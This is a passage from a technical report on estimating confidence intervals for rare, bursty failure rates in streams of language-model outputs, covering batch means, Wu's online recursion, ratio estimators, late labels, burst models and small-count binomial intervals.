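| Batch length | Average estimate of τ | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
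| 1 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 100 | 1.1 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 46% |
| 10,000 | 7.5 | 78% |
| 50,000 | 15.2 | 92% |
| 100,000 | 17.0 | 94% |

The interleaved curve is flat at first, so an operator who stopped at a batch length of 100 would conclude that the outputs were independent. The curve then climbs over three orders of magnitude in batch length. It also becomes noisy at the longest lengths, because even when the batch means are normally distributed, the estimate has a standard deviation of 27% for batches of 50,000 and 39% for batches of 100,000. A real curve may therefore bend down before reaching its true level.

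The operator can use knowledge of the traffic to settle the batch length when the curve leaves it open. If a typical user's outputs are spread over two hours, ten-minute batches are too short however flat the curve looks, and daily cycles may call for batches of whole days. Since using a few long batches widens the interval so little, it is reasonable to start with a batch length between a twentieth and a tenth of the stream and use m* from a pilot only as a lower limit. If m* exceeds a tenth of the stream, the relative bias at that length is already more than 25%, and the better remedy is a longer stream.

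## Updating the interval as outputs arrive

The best batch length grows as a live stream gets longer, which complicates a dashboard that refreshes the interval with every output. The running failure rate is easy to update. If p̂ is the rate over n outputs, the rate after the next one is (np̂ + Xₙ₊₁)/(n + 1), so a program has to store only n and p̂. The classical variance estimate cannot be updated this way. As Wu points out, changing the batch length means recomputing every batch mean, so the program has to keep all the labels.

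In the running example, the best length for overlapping batches is about 510 after a million outputs and rises to 511 about 6,000 outputs later. Each of the roughly one million batches then gains an output, and correcting the sum of their squared deviations requires knowing the label each one gained. Keeping the length at 510 would avoid this, but the bias G/m would remain however much data arrived.

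### Wu's recursion

Wu's solution is to make later batches longer and leave finished ones unchanged. He calls the batches blocks. Block k starts at output aₖ, and the operator sets the starting points in advance.

After each output, the algorithm takes the stretch from the start of the current block through that output. If the stretch contains l outputs and W failures, its failure count differs from the expected count by W − lp̂. The square of this difference averages about lσ² once the stretch is long compared with the range of dependence between outputs. The sum of the squares over all n stretches, divided by the sum of their lengths, therefore estimates σ².

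Because p̂ changes with every output, the program would seem to need all the old stretches again each time. Expanding the square shows that it doesn't:

Σ(W − lp̂)² = ΣW² − 2p̂ ΣlW + p̂² Σl²

The three sums on the right do not involve p̂, so the program can accumulate them as it goes and insert the latest p̂ at the end. It stores nine numbers:

- n, the number of outputs so far, and p̂, their failure rate
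- k, the number of the current block, and aₖ, the output at which it started
- W, the number of failures in the current block so far
- V, the sum of W² over all stretches
- U, the sum of lW
- q, the sum of l²
- v, the sum of l

When an output arrives, the program does the following.

1. If the output starts a new block, increase k by one, look up the new aₖ, and set W to the new label. Otherwise, add the label to W.
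2. Update n and p̂, and compute l = n − aₖ + 1.
3. Add W² to V, lW to U, l² to q and l to v.
4. Compute σ̂² = (V − 2Up̂ + qp̂²)/v and report p̂ ± 1.96 σ̂/√n.

For example, suppose ten outputs have the labels 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 and blocks start at outputs 1, 2, 5 and 8.

| Output | Label | l | W | V | U | q | v | p̂ | σ̂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
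| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 15 | 7 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 14 | 29 | 13 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 14 | 30 | 14 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 14 | 34 | 16 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 19 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

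Output 5 starts a new block, so W restarts at 1 even though the run of failures began at output 4. At output 6, the stretch holds two outputs and two failures, which adds 4 to V, 4 to U, 4 to q and 2 to v. After ten outputs, the estimate is (10 − 8.4 + 3.87)/19 = 0.288. The ordinary variance p̂(1 − p̂) is 0.21, so the estimated inflation factor is 1.4. Ten labels are far too few for a useful interval, but the computation per update does not grow as more outputs arrive.

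### How fast the blocks should grow

The blocks in this example start at k^(3/2), rounded down. Wu's general schedule is c × k^h, also rounded down, where c is a positive constant and h is greater than 1. (Wu calls the exponent p, but this report uses p for the failure rate.) A larger h makes the blocks grow faster, which reduces the bias but leaves fewer blocks to average over.

With h = 3/2, the block length grows as the cube root of n, like the best fixed batch length. The average stretch contains about (9/16)c^(2/3)n^(1/3) outputs, and the bias is G divided by that average. The variance is about (16/9)σ⁴c^(2/3)/n^(2/3), so the bias and the standard deviation both shrink as n^(−1/3), the same rate as for ordinary batches.

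The choice of 3/2 assumes that the dependence fades fairly quickly. Wu measures how much a disturbance at one time helps to predict the output j places later, and requires the sum of these effects, each multiplied by j, to be finite. If the sum is finite with √j as the multiplier but not with j, his formula gives h = 2, and the error shrinks more slowly, as n^(−1/4).

The constant c matters at least as much as the exponent. The mean squared error is smallest when c is about 1.89|G|/σ², which is 18 in the running example. The blocks are then about 1,000 outputs long by the end of the million. With c = 1, they would be only 150 outputs long, and the average estimate of τ would be about 16 instead of 19. On the stream of 1,000 interleaved users, the average estimate with c = 1 would be about 1.1. Wu suggests estimating c from a pilot, but that pilot has the same difficulty with weak correlations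 as the pilots for a fixed batch length.

At the best c, the error of Wu's estimate is 4/3 times the error of overlapping batches of the best fixed length. For the running example, the formulas give 4.3% of σ² for Wu's estimate and 3.2% for overlapping batches. As before, these figures omit the much larger error from having only about 100 runs of failures. That error is 24% for overlapping batches but about 28% for Wu's estimate, because a run near the start of a long block falls in many more stretches than one near the end.

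Wu shows that doubling the block length each time, with blocks starting at outputs 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, fails even for independent, normally distributed observations with a known mean. At the end of any block, that block has three quarters of the weight in the estimate, and the block before it has three sixteenths. The estimate is right on average, but its standard deviation stays at about 89% of σ² however long the stream becomes. This is roughly the precision of three or four ordinary batches, for which a multiplier of 1.96 is much too small.

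Doubling works if all the batches double together. A program might store failure counts for up to 40 equal batches. When all 40 are full, it adds neighbouring counts in pairs, leaving 20 batches of twice the length, and continues with batches of that new length. Leung and Chan (2022), in *On Nonparametric Estimation in Online Problems*, attribute this kind of method, called dynamic batch means, to Yeh and Schmeiser. They note that it needs only constant time and memory but may give an inconsistent estimate of σ². The multiplier from Student's t distribution compensates for that, as it does with any fixed number of batches. Merging pairs is probably the simplest adequate method for an interval read at one chosen time.

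### More accurate online estimators

Later estimators have recovered the accuracy lost with Wu's recursion. The table shows mean squared errors from Leung and Chan's comparison, relative to the error of overlapping batches of the best fixed length. Two of the rules compared, both by Chan and Yau, change the shape of the stretches.

| Estimator | Relative mean squared error | Memory |
|---|---|---|
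| Wu | 1.78 | Constant |
| Chan and Yau, trapezoidal rule | 1.20 | Constant |
| Chan and Yau, parallelogram rule | 1.12 | Grows as n^(1/3) |
| Leung and Chan, constant-memory version | 1.01 | Constant |
| Leung and Chan, main version | 0.96 | Grows as n^(1/3) |

Leung and Chan explain that the earlier recursions lose accuracy because the weight they give a pair of outputs depends on where the pair falls in the stream, as well as on the distance between the two outputs. In a stationary stream, pairs with the same spacing carry the same information, so they should get the same weight.

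Their own estimator pairs each new output with the s outputs before it and gives a pair at distance k the weight 1 − k/t. Both s and t grow as the cube root of n. A change in t would normally mean reweighting every old pair, but the weighted sum of products splits into two parts:

Σ(1 − k/t)XᵢXⱼ = ΣXᵢXⱼ − (1/t) ΣkXᵢXⱼ

The program accumulates the two sums on the right separately and divides the second by the current t only when computing an estimate. It corrects for p̂ as Wu's algorithm does, with a few more sums.

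The main version must store the latest s labels so it can drop the oldest one. In the running example, s is about 520 after a million outputs, which takes 65 bytes at one bit per label. The constant-memory version avoids storing labels by letting the window grow to twice its intended length before cutting it back. The memory saved is negligible for a failure dashboard, but it could matter in simulations with many large variables.

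Equal weights also bring the error from the number of runs back to 24%. Below that level, the choice among these estimators makes almost no difference when failures are this rare. One disadvantage is that the estimate is no longer a sum of squares, so it can be negative. Leung and Chan's software includes an adjustment for negative estimates.

Automatic tuning is more useful to an operator. The program estimates G with a similar recursion and uses it to set s and t, which roughly doubles the computation. In a test on a strongly correlated series, the results were very close to those from the true constants, while those from a pilot of 500 observations were visibly off. Automatic tuning could still begin with windows far too short for interleaved traffic, because it also estimates G from short windows.

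Leung and Chan also tested whether estimating σ² once is enough. They monitored a correlated series for a change in its mean, starting from 400 observations. The false alarm rate was considerably further from the intended 5% when they fixed σ² at its initial estimate than when they kept updating it.

### Faster convergence under stronger assumptions

The mean squared error of the estimators in the table shrinks as n^(−2/3). The estimator of Agrawal and colleagues has an error that shrinks faster, as 1/n. Like them, it does constant work per output and stores no past observations, but it assumes that the program can observe the state of a finite Markov chain.

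For each state, the algorithm estimates how many more failures than average to expect from now on. In the running example, the state is the latest label, and the expected number of failures is ten higher starting from a failure, counting that failure, than starting from an acceptable output. σ² can be written as twice the covariance between the label and this expected excess, minus γ₀. In the example, that gives 2 × 10γ₀ − γ₀ = 19γ₀, the correct value. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of each quantity in the formula and corrects it slightly after every output, a technique called stochastic approximation.

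In real traffic, the state would have to include what every active user is doing. If the program used only the latest label on the interleaved stream, it would converge quickly to an inflation factor of about 1.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove a bound on the error for streams of any finite length, which the batch methods here lack. The bound depends on how quickly the chain moves between states and is very loose when failures are rare. With the transition probabilities of the running example, the theorem's conditions on the step sizes imply that the bound starts to shrink only after more than 10¹⁸ outputs. The guarantee is therefore of no use here, although the algorithm may do much better in practice.

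Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent*, adapt Wu's approach to a standard method for training statistical models, whose successive estimates are correlated. Their recursion uses the total of each block instead of every stretch within it, needs constant memory and keeps the n^(−2/3) rate. For a single failure rate, its mean squared error works out to about 1.4 times that of overlapping batches, compared with 1.78 times for Wu's, and its arithmetic is simpler.

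They also give a less biased version, whose mean squared error shrinks as (log n)/n. Its blocks grow only logarithmically, which is safe if the dependence decays geometrically and the operator chooses a constant large enough for the rate of decay. In their simulations of linear regression with a step size of 0.025, the nominal 95% interval had the following coverage.

| Steps | Plain recursion | Reduced bias |
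|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 28% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 84% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 91% | 95% |

Some of the early shortfall may come from the training method's starting point, which a traffic stream does not have. Still, the faster rate made almost no difference until the stream was long.

If dependence stops beyond a known lag L, the program can add the autocovariances up to that lag. *An efficient stochastic generalized method of moments estimator for nonlinear moment models* (2026) does this recursively and proves that it works. If dependence only fades, the paper suggests using the linearly falling weights of overlapping batches, with a cut-off that grows with the stream, but it does not prove that this works. Operators rarely know L, although the longest session may provide a rough value.

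### Batches of clock time

All these methods define batches by the number of outputs, but the causes of dependence mostly operate over periods of time. A session may last two hours whether the service produces a thousand outputs in that time or a million. An operator may therefore prefer to batch by the hour, but then the batches contain different numbers of outputs.

*Online Generalized Method of Moments for Time Series* (Leung, Shen and colleagues, 2025) deals with data that arrive in batches of varying size. The method estimates an unknown quantity from the condition that a function of the data averages zero. It sums that function over each new batch and adds the result to running totals. For a failure rate, the function is Xₜ − p. If batch j contains Nⱼ outputs and Fⱼ failures, its sum is Fⱼ − pNⱼ, the number of failures above or below the expected number.

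These sums lead directly to an interval. Let N be the total number of outputs, so that p̂ = (F₁ + … + F_b)/N. Then

p̂ − p = [(F₁ − pN₁) + … + (F_b − pN_b)] / N

If the batches are long enough, the terms in the square brackets are nearly uncorrelated, and their squares show how much the sum varies. Replacing p with p̂ gives the residuals Rⱼ = Fⱼ − p̂Nⱼ, which always add up to zero. The standard error is

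SE = √[b/(b − 1) × (R₁² + … + R_b²)] / N

and the interval is p̂ ± t × SE, with b − 1 degrees of freedom. When every batch has the same size, this is exactly the ordinary batch-means interval. Survey statisticians call p̂ a ratio estimator because its numerator and denominator both vary from batch to batch.

For example, suppose a day's million outputs fall into six four-hour batches as follows.

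| Hours | Outputs Nⱼ | Failures Fⱼ | Expected p̂Nⱼ | Residual Rⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 60,000 | 29 | 60 | −31 |
| 4–8 | 40,000 | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| 8–12 | 140,000 | 93 | 140 | −47 |
| 12–16 | 260,000 | 344 | 260 | +84 |
| 16–20 | 300,000 | 241 | 300 | −59 |
| 20–24 | 200,000 | 233 | 200 | +33 |

The squared residuals add up to 15,196. Multiplying by 6/5 and taking the square root gives 135 failures, so the standard error is 0.000135. With five degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.57, and the interval is 0.001 ± 0.00035. The estimated inflation factor is 18.3.

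Averaging the six failure rates instead would give the early morning's 40,000 outputs as much weight as the evening's 300,000. This would estimate the average rate over time rather than the rate per output, and would raise the standard error to 0.00016.

When batch sizes differ this much, b/(b − 1) is slightly too small. If the variance of each residual sum is proportional to the number of outputs in the batch, the correct factor is 1/(1 − Σ(Nⱼ/N)²), which is 1.29 here instead of 1.2. The large batches also dominate the variance estimate. Matching the variance of that estimate to a chi-square distribution, as for overlapping batches, gives about 3.8 degrees of freedom instead of five. Together, the two corrections widen the interval to 0.001 ± 0.00040. They matter less with more batches.

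### Counts per minute

Once the batch length is fixed, an operator can update the ratio interval from six numbers: b and the sums of Fⱼ, Nⱼ, Fⱼ², FⱼNⱼ and Nⱼ². The sum of squared residuals is ΣFⱼ² − 2p̂ ΣFⱼNⱼ + p̂² ΣNⱼ², the same expansion that Wu uses. But these sums, like Wu's, are specific to the batches used to compute them. If users' sessions last longer than expected and the operator wants to double the batch length, the new ΣFⱼ² can't be calculated from the old one.

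It is safer to store the counts before squaring them. Recording the number of outputs and the number of failures each minute produces 1,440 pairs a day, or about 526,000 a year. At eight bytes per number, a year of pairs takes less than nine megabytes, however heavy the traffic. Adding up 60 consecutive pairs gives the counts for an hour, and adding up 1,440 gives the counts for a day. The operator can therefore try any batch length from a minute upwards, start batches at any minute so that they overlap, and plot σ̂² against batch length for traffic recorded months earlier.

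Per-minute counts lose the order of outputs within each minute, but that order doesn't matter for batches longer than a minute. Recomputing the interval from a day of counts takes a few thousand additions, so a dashboard that refreshes once a minute hardly needs a recursive estimator. A recursive estimator is more useful when the interval must change with every output, or when a service tracks very many streams, such as one for each customer and type of failure.

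### Late labels

Grades often arrive late, especially when people do the grading. A late grade belongs to the minute in which the model produced the output. If it were counted in the minute of grading, a reviewer who worked through a backlog in one afternoon would create an artificial burst.

If the program stores counts per minute, a late label changes only one minute's pair of counts. The program adds 1 to that minute's outputs and, if the label is a failure, 1 to its failures. If a reviewer later overturns a failure, the program subtracts 1 from the failures and leaves the outputs unchanged. The program can't correct Wu's nine numbers this way, because a late failure raises W for every later stretch in its block and the program has not kept those values. An operator who uses his recursion must run it with enough delay for the grades to be complete.

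Each pair should count only outputs that already have a grade. Recent rates are still biased if failures take longer to grade than acceptable outputs, for example because they go to a second reviewer. Suppose that after an hour graders have finished 90% of the acceptable outputs but only 60% of the failures. A true rate of 0.001 then appears as 0.00067, so the measured rate for the latest hour is always about a third too low. A wider error bar does not correct this bias. The operator can leave out the most recent minutes until nearly all their grades are in, or can use past delays to estimate how many failures are still ungraded.

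### Sliding windows

Many dashboards show the rate over the last 24 hours instead of the whole history. Wu's sums only grow, and the program cannot remove an old output from them without its block's history. If the program stores counts, it can add the newest hour to the six sums and subtract the oldest. If the window moves every minute, the program can divide the last 1,440 minutes into 24 new batches each time.

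Successive readings of such a window share most of their data. Two 24-hour windows an hour apart differ only by the hour that entered and the hour that left. If traffic is equal in each hour and an hour is long enough to make hourly failure rates nearly independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2/24), or 0.29, times that of one reading. An operator who treated the windows as unrelated would use √2 instead, which is about five times too large, and could overlook a sharp rise in the latest hour.

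A short window also limits the batch length. If dependence lasts several hours, a 24-hour window contains too few batches that are long enough. The operator can instead estimate the inflation factor τ from several weeks of longer batches and apply it to the current window, which gives a standard error of √(τp̂(1 − p̂)/n). This assumes that failures are as bursty now as they were in those weeks, but it allows the failure rate itself to have changed.

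With exponential weights, each batch loses influence gradually instead of dropping out all at once, as it does with a window. Leung and colleagues suggest these weights for long streams whose parameters change over time, but they leave the matching estimator of the long-run variance to future work.

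## Rare failures and batches with none

When failures are rare, most per-minute failure counts are zero, and so are most batch means. In the running example, the batch length with the smallest mean squared error is about 510 outputs. A batch of 512 contains no failure if its first output is acceptable and none of the next 511 starts a run, which has probability 0.999 × 0.9999⁵¹¹, or about 95%. A million outputs make 1,953 such batches, and about 100 of them contain failures.

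Batches without failures do not bias the estimate of σ², because its bias depends only on the autocovariances. But when few batches contain failures, the estimate is less precise than the formulas for normal batch means imply. When a whole window contains only a few bursts, the symmetric interval also fails.

### Intervals below zero and intervals with no width

A failure rate cannot be negative, but a symmetric interval can extend below zero. Kott, Andersson and Nerman (2001) call this perverse in *Two-Sided Coverage Intervals for Small Proportions Based on Survey Data*. For small p̂, the lower end is about p̂ − 1.96√(τp̂/n), which is negative whenever the effective number of failures, np̂/τ, is below 1.96², or 3.84. Keeping the interval above zero takes four failures if outputs are independent, but 73 in the running example, or about 73,000 outputs.

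If all the failures fall in one batch, the batch-means standard error equals the estimated failure rate p̂, however many failures there are. With 20 batches, the interval then runs from −1.09p̂ to 3.09p̂. The lower end provides no information because a failure rate cannot be negative.

If there are no failures, every batch mean is zero and the interval is 0 ± 0. This can happen often even when many failures are expected. In the running example, a window of 20,000 outputs averages 20 failures but only two runs of failures, so 13.5% of such windows contain none. If failures were independent, the probability of an empty window would be about two in a billion.

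Windows with very few failures have a similar problem, because a low p̂ also makes the estimated standard error small. If the operator knew that τ was 19 and used p̂ ± 1.96√(τp̂/n) on windows of 20,000 outputs, the interval would cover the true rate only 78% of the time. Nearly all the misses would come from windows with three failures or fewer, where the whole interval lies below the true rate.

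### Failures as bursts that arrive at random

A simple model explains both these figures and the burst formula for τ in the first section. Suppose bursts start independently and at a constant average rate, so the number of bursts in the stream, N, follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. Each burst contributes a random number of failures, B, and burst sizes are independent. The total number of failures is then a compound Poisson variable.

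Given N, the total number of failures W has mean N × E[B] and variance N × Var(B). The overall variance is the average of that variance plus the variance of that mean:

Var(W) = E[N]Var(B) + Var(N)E[B]²

A Poisson variable has equal mean and variance, so both E[N] and Var(N) are λ, and the right-hand side becomes λ(Var(B) + E[B]²), or λE[B²]. If the same expected number of rare failures were unrelated, the variance would be about equal to the mean, λE[B]. The ratio of the two variances is the inflation factor:

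τ = E[B²] / E[B]

This is also the average size of the burst that contains a randomly chosen failure, so it is never smaller than the plain average E[B].

An operator who can group failures into bursts, for example by user, can estimate τ without batches by dividing the sum of the squared burst sizes by the number of failures. If four users account for 1, 1, 2 and 6 failures, the estimate is 42/10 = 4.2, which is larger than the average burst size of 2.5.

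The estimate depends on identifying the bursts correctly. If one post leads a hundred users to the same jailbreak, their failures form a single burst, and counting each user's failures as a separate burst makes τ much too small. The model also does not account for slow changes in how often bursts start.

### The number of bursts limits precision

Suppose the batches are much longer than the bursts but short enough that few batches contain two of them. The non-zero batch counts are then essentially the burst sizes, and σ̂² is proportional to the sum of their squares. Applying the variance argument to B² instead of B shows that this sum has mean λE[B²] and variance λE[B⁴]. Its standard deviation relative to its mean is therefore

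√(E[B⁴] / (λE[B²]²))

In the running example E[B⁴] is about 205,000, E[B²] is 190 and λ is 100, which gives the 24% error mentioned in earlier sections.

When the batches are long enough to contain several bursts each, the usual error from having few batches is added. The relative variance of σ̂² is then about

2/(b − 1) + E[B⁴]/(λE[B²]²)

The total relative error in the running example is 40% with 20 batches, 28% with 100 and 24% with 1,000. Reducing it to 10% would take at least 570 bursts, or 5.7 million outputs, however many batches the operator used.

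The required number of bursts depends on how much their sizes vary. In each row of the table, the averages are 100 bursts per million outputs and ten failures per burst.

| Burst sizes | τ | Relative error of σ̂² with many short batches |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 10 | 10% |
| As in the running example | 19 | 24% |
| 90% have 1 failure, 10% have 91 | 83 | 32% |
| 99% have 1 failure, 1% have 901 | 812 | 100% |

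In the last row, 37% of streams contain no large burst. An operator with such a stream sees about 99 unrelated failures, estimates τ at about 1 and reports a rate of 0.0001 ± 0.00002, when the true rate is 0.001. Nothing in the stream indicates that the interval is wrong. Only a longer history or knowledge of how failures arise could show that large bursts are possible.

When burst sizes vary moderately, τ is easier to estimate than σ². A few unusually long runs raise both σ̂² and p̂, so some of the error cancels when the operator divides one by the other. In the running example, the cancellation reduces the error due to burst sizes from 24% to 14%. With 20 batches, the total error in τ̂ is still about 35%, because most of it comes from having so few batches.

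### When nothing has failed

Suppose n outputs have arrived and none has failed. If outputs fail independently at rate p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ. It falls to 5% when np is about 3, so 3/n is an upper 95% limit for the failure rate, a result known as the rule of three. Sheahan and Carroll use the same calculation to describe their study's sensitivity. In 100,000 sampled conversations, a failure with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

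When failures come in bursts, a clean stream means that no burst occurred, which has probability e^(−λ). The data therefore limit the expected number of bursts to about 3. Each burst brings E[B] failures on average, so the upper limit for the failure rate is

3E[B] / n

For 20,000 clean outputs from the running example, this gives 0.0015. The ordinary rule gives 0.00015, which is below the true rate of 0.001. Since 13.5% of windows of this length are clean, the ordinary rule would exclude the true rate at least that often.

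A stream with no failures provides no information about the mean burst size, E[B], because it is equally compatible with rare single failures and with equally rare bursts of a hundred. The operator therefore has to take the burst size from an earlier period or a similar type of failure. With bursts of about 11 failures, as in the WildChat example from the first section, the limit on the failure rate would be 33/n. An operator with no basis for a burst size can still report the limit on the rate of bursts, which is 3/n per output.

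An operator can estimate E[B], the mean number of failures per burst, from earlier batches even if the log does not identify users. If bursts arrive at random, the proportion of batches with no failures is e^(−m), where m is the expected number of bursts per batch. In the running example, 94.9% of batches of 512 have no failures, which implies 0.052 bursts per batch, or about 102 bursts in a million outputs. Dividing the 1,000 failures by 102 gives 9.8 failures per burst, close to the true value of 10. This method works only if batches are much longer than bursts and much shorter than the gaps between them. With 1,000 interleaved users, the bursts overlap, so no batch length meets both conditions and the operator has to group failures by user.

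The operator may have an estimate of τ from past batch means but not of E[B]. Replacing n with the effective sample size in the ordinary rule gives a limit of 3τ/n, which is at least as high as 3E[B]/n. In the running example, the two limits are 57/n and 30/n. If the true rate were 57/n, the probability of seeing no failures would be 0.3%, compared with 5% at a 95% limit, so 3τ/n is more cautious than it needs to be.

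The difference is largest when burst sizes vary a lot. For the last row of the table above, 3τ/n is about 2,400/n, while 3E[B]/n is still 30/n. A few very large bursts greatly increase the variance of the failure count, but they hardly affect the probability that no burst occurs.

Jeffreys smoothing avoids an estimate of zero but does not provide an upper limit. Williams and colleagues use it so that they can compute ratios between rates, adding half a failure to the count and one to the sample size. With no failures in 700,000 items, the smoothed rate is 0.07 per 100,000, while the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.43 per 100,000.

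If failures are too rare to appear in the log, an operator can also test the model directly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample from a version of the model altered to fail more often, then reweight the results to apply to the original. This lets them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. These probabilities are for particular prompts, so the operator would still need to know how often users send similar ones.

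### Binomial intervals with an effective sample size

Two standard intervals for proportions remain usable at low counts. The Wilson interval contains every rate p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from the candidate rate p instead of the estimate p̂, so the standard error doesn't vanish when p̂ is zero. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It excludes a rate if, at that rate, the probability of seeing at least as many failures as observed, or at most as many, would be below 2.5%. When a stream has no failures, the upper limit is about 3.8/n for Wilson and 3.7/n for Clopper–Pearson. Both are higher than 3/n because a two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% for error on each side.

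For independent data, the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals both work well. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) tests them and the symmetric interval at a failure rate of one in a million, with samples of 15 to 18 million. The symmetric interval covered the true rate 92% to 95% of the time, Wilson 94% to 96% and Clopper–Pearson 96% to 97%. The differences are larger in small samples. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that with fewer than 50 observations and a proportion near one, the symmetric interval's coverage sometimes fell to about 60%, while coverage of the other two remained adequate. The same applies to proportions near zero, because swapping successes and failures turns a proportion near one into one near zero.

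To allow for dependence, the operator replaces n with n* = n/τ and the number of failures with n*p̂, which doesn't have to be a whole number. Survey statisticians developed this approach because people from the same household or neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. Graubard and Korn (1998) applied it to the Clopper–Pearson interval in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* and used it to estimate the prevalence of HIV and cocaine use. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* makes the same substitution in the Wilson interval.

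The next table shows the results with τ = 19.

| Interval | No failures in 20,000 outputs | 20 failures in 20,000 outputs | 1,000 failures in a million outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0 to 0 | −0.0009 to 0.0029 | 0.00073 to 0.00127 |
| Wilson | 0 to 0.0036 | 0.0002 to 0.0054 | 0.00076 to 0.00131 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 0.0035 | 0.00003 to 0.0054 | 0.00075 to 0.00131 |

The choice of interval matters little with a million outputs, but with 20,000 the upper limits differ by almost a factor of two. Under the burst model, the Wilson interval covers the true rate in 95% of windows of 20,000 outputs, the Clopper–Pearson interval in 98%, and the symmetric interval in 78%.

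The Wilson figure is partly luck. A binomial count with the same mean and variance is less skewed than the real failure count, so the misses all occur in windows with unusually many failures, where the whole interval lies above the true rate. An operator who mainly wants to avoid underestimating the rate may find this acceptable, but false alarms would occur about twice as often as the 2.5% expected on that side.

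These calculations assume that τ is known. When an operator estimates it from batches, Korn and Graubard's method also multiplies n* by the square of a ratio of two t multipliers. The numerator has n − 1 degrees of freedom, and the denominator has the number of clusters minus the number of strata (the separate groups from which a survey draws its clusters), which is b − 1 for a single stream. In the earlier example with 20 batches and an estimated τ of 18.4, the ratio is 1.96/2.093, and multiplying by its square reduces n* from about 54,300 to 47,700. The Clopper–Pearson interval is then 0.00074 to 0.00133, compared with 0.00072 to 0.00128 for the symmetric one.

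The most extensive evidence on coverage comes from *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* (2018). Franco, Little and colleagues simulated 648 combinations of survey design, sample size and prevalence, drawing 10,000 samples for each. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals generally performed well when they used the true effective sample size. When they estimated it from the data, coverage of every interval fell below 95% in clustered samples, which they attribute mainly to uncertainty in that estimate. They recommend the Wilson interval or a similar Bayesian one, and Clopper–Pearson only where low coverage would be especially harmful.

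Franco and colleagues improved coverage by estimating n* from a simple model with the same correlation within every cluster. The model is unrealistic, but the benefit of a less variable n* outweighed the bias. Taking τ from several weeks of traffic, as the previous section suggested for short windows, should help in a similar way. The simulated prevalences ranged from 5% to 30%, far above most failure rates, but the effective number of expected positives ranged from about 1 to 100, which includes the running example's 53.

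Results may differ for other designs. In *Confidence Intervals for Proportions Estimated from Complex Sample Designs*, Gray, Haslett and Kuzmicich (2004) wanted to use Korn and Graubard's method for a survey of problem gambling in New Zealand, but were concerned that the original simulations used a few large clusters, while their survey had thousands of households with one respondent each. They developed a resampling method and found that it compared favourably. A stream cut into 20 long batches is closer to the design used in the original simulations.

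Samples with no positives are the main weakness. Franco and colleagues excluded samples with an estimated variance of zero, so their coverage figures do not apply here. For these samples, the formula for n* becomes 0/0. According to Ashley, Lee and Barden, in *Confidence Intervals for Proportion Estimates in Complex Samples for Performance Audits*, Korn and Graubard's method then sets n* equal to n. This removes the correction for dependence when the data cannot be used to estimate its size.

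Korn and Graubard pointed out the danger themselves. Suppose a population consists of clusters of 100 people, and everyone is positive in a tenth of the clusters and nobody in the rest. A survey of ten whole clusters finds no positives 35% of the time. When that happens, the method treats the thousand people as independent and gives an upper limit of 0.3%, although the true prevalence is 10%. Counting the ten clusters as ten observations would give a limit of 26%.

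Ashley and colleagues, statisticians at the US Government Accountability Office, found the same problem in simulated audits. In one stratified design, coverage fell below 91% in some settings, which they traced to samples where either none or all of the items had errors. According to R Documentation, none of the methods in *svyciprop*, a function in R's survey package, works when the observed proportion is exactly 0 or 1. For a stream with no observed failures, an operator should therefore supply a past value of τ or E[B] instead of relying on the software's default.

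Ashley and colleagues also quote Cochran's rule for when the normal approximation is adequate, which requires about 80 observed cases for very small proportions. Their audit software applies the rule to effective failures, which would require about 1,520 actual failures in the running example. A million outputs are not quite enough by this standard, although the intervals in the table above already differ little.

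### OpenAI's detection threshold

Clustering also affects the probability of discovering a new type of failure. Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that no new type of misbehaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic above a detectable rate. They assumed that their audit would find any type with at least ten hits in the sample, and that there would be at most ten new types. They allowed a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% per type. With about 700,000 sampled items, they calculated a detection threshold of 0.00286%.

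At that rate, the expected number of hits is 700,000 × 0.0000286, or 20. A Poisson count with mean 20 has a 0.5% chance of being nine or less. A miss becomes more likely at lower rates.

Suppose that the sampled hits came in groups of five. The expected number of hits would still be 20, but they would come in an average of only four groups, and the audit would need at least two groups to reach ten hits. The probability of seeing none or one is e⁻⁴ × (1 + 4), or about 9%. Bringing that probability back to 0.5% would require an expected 7.4 groups, which raises the threshold to about 0.0053%. If the groups varied in size like the bursts in the running example, with ten hits on average, the probability of a miss at the original threshold would be 37%.

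OpenAI's threshold is still valid despite this, because the study sampled user turns uniformly and the threshold refers to a realised rate, the prevalence within a fixed two-week window. The number of hits is therefore nearly binomial, so the rule of three also holds. Groups of five would be a serious concern if the study had graded consecutive turns, or every turn of the sampled conversations.

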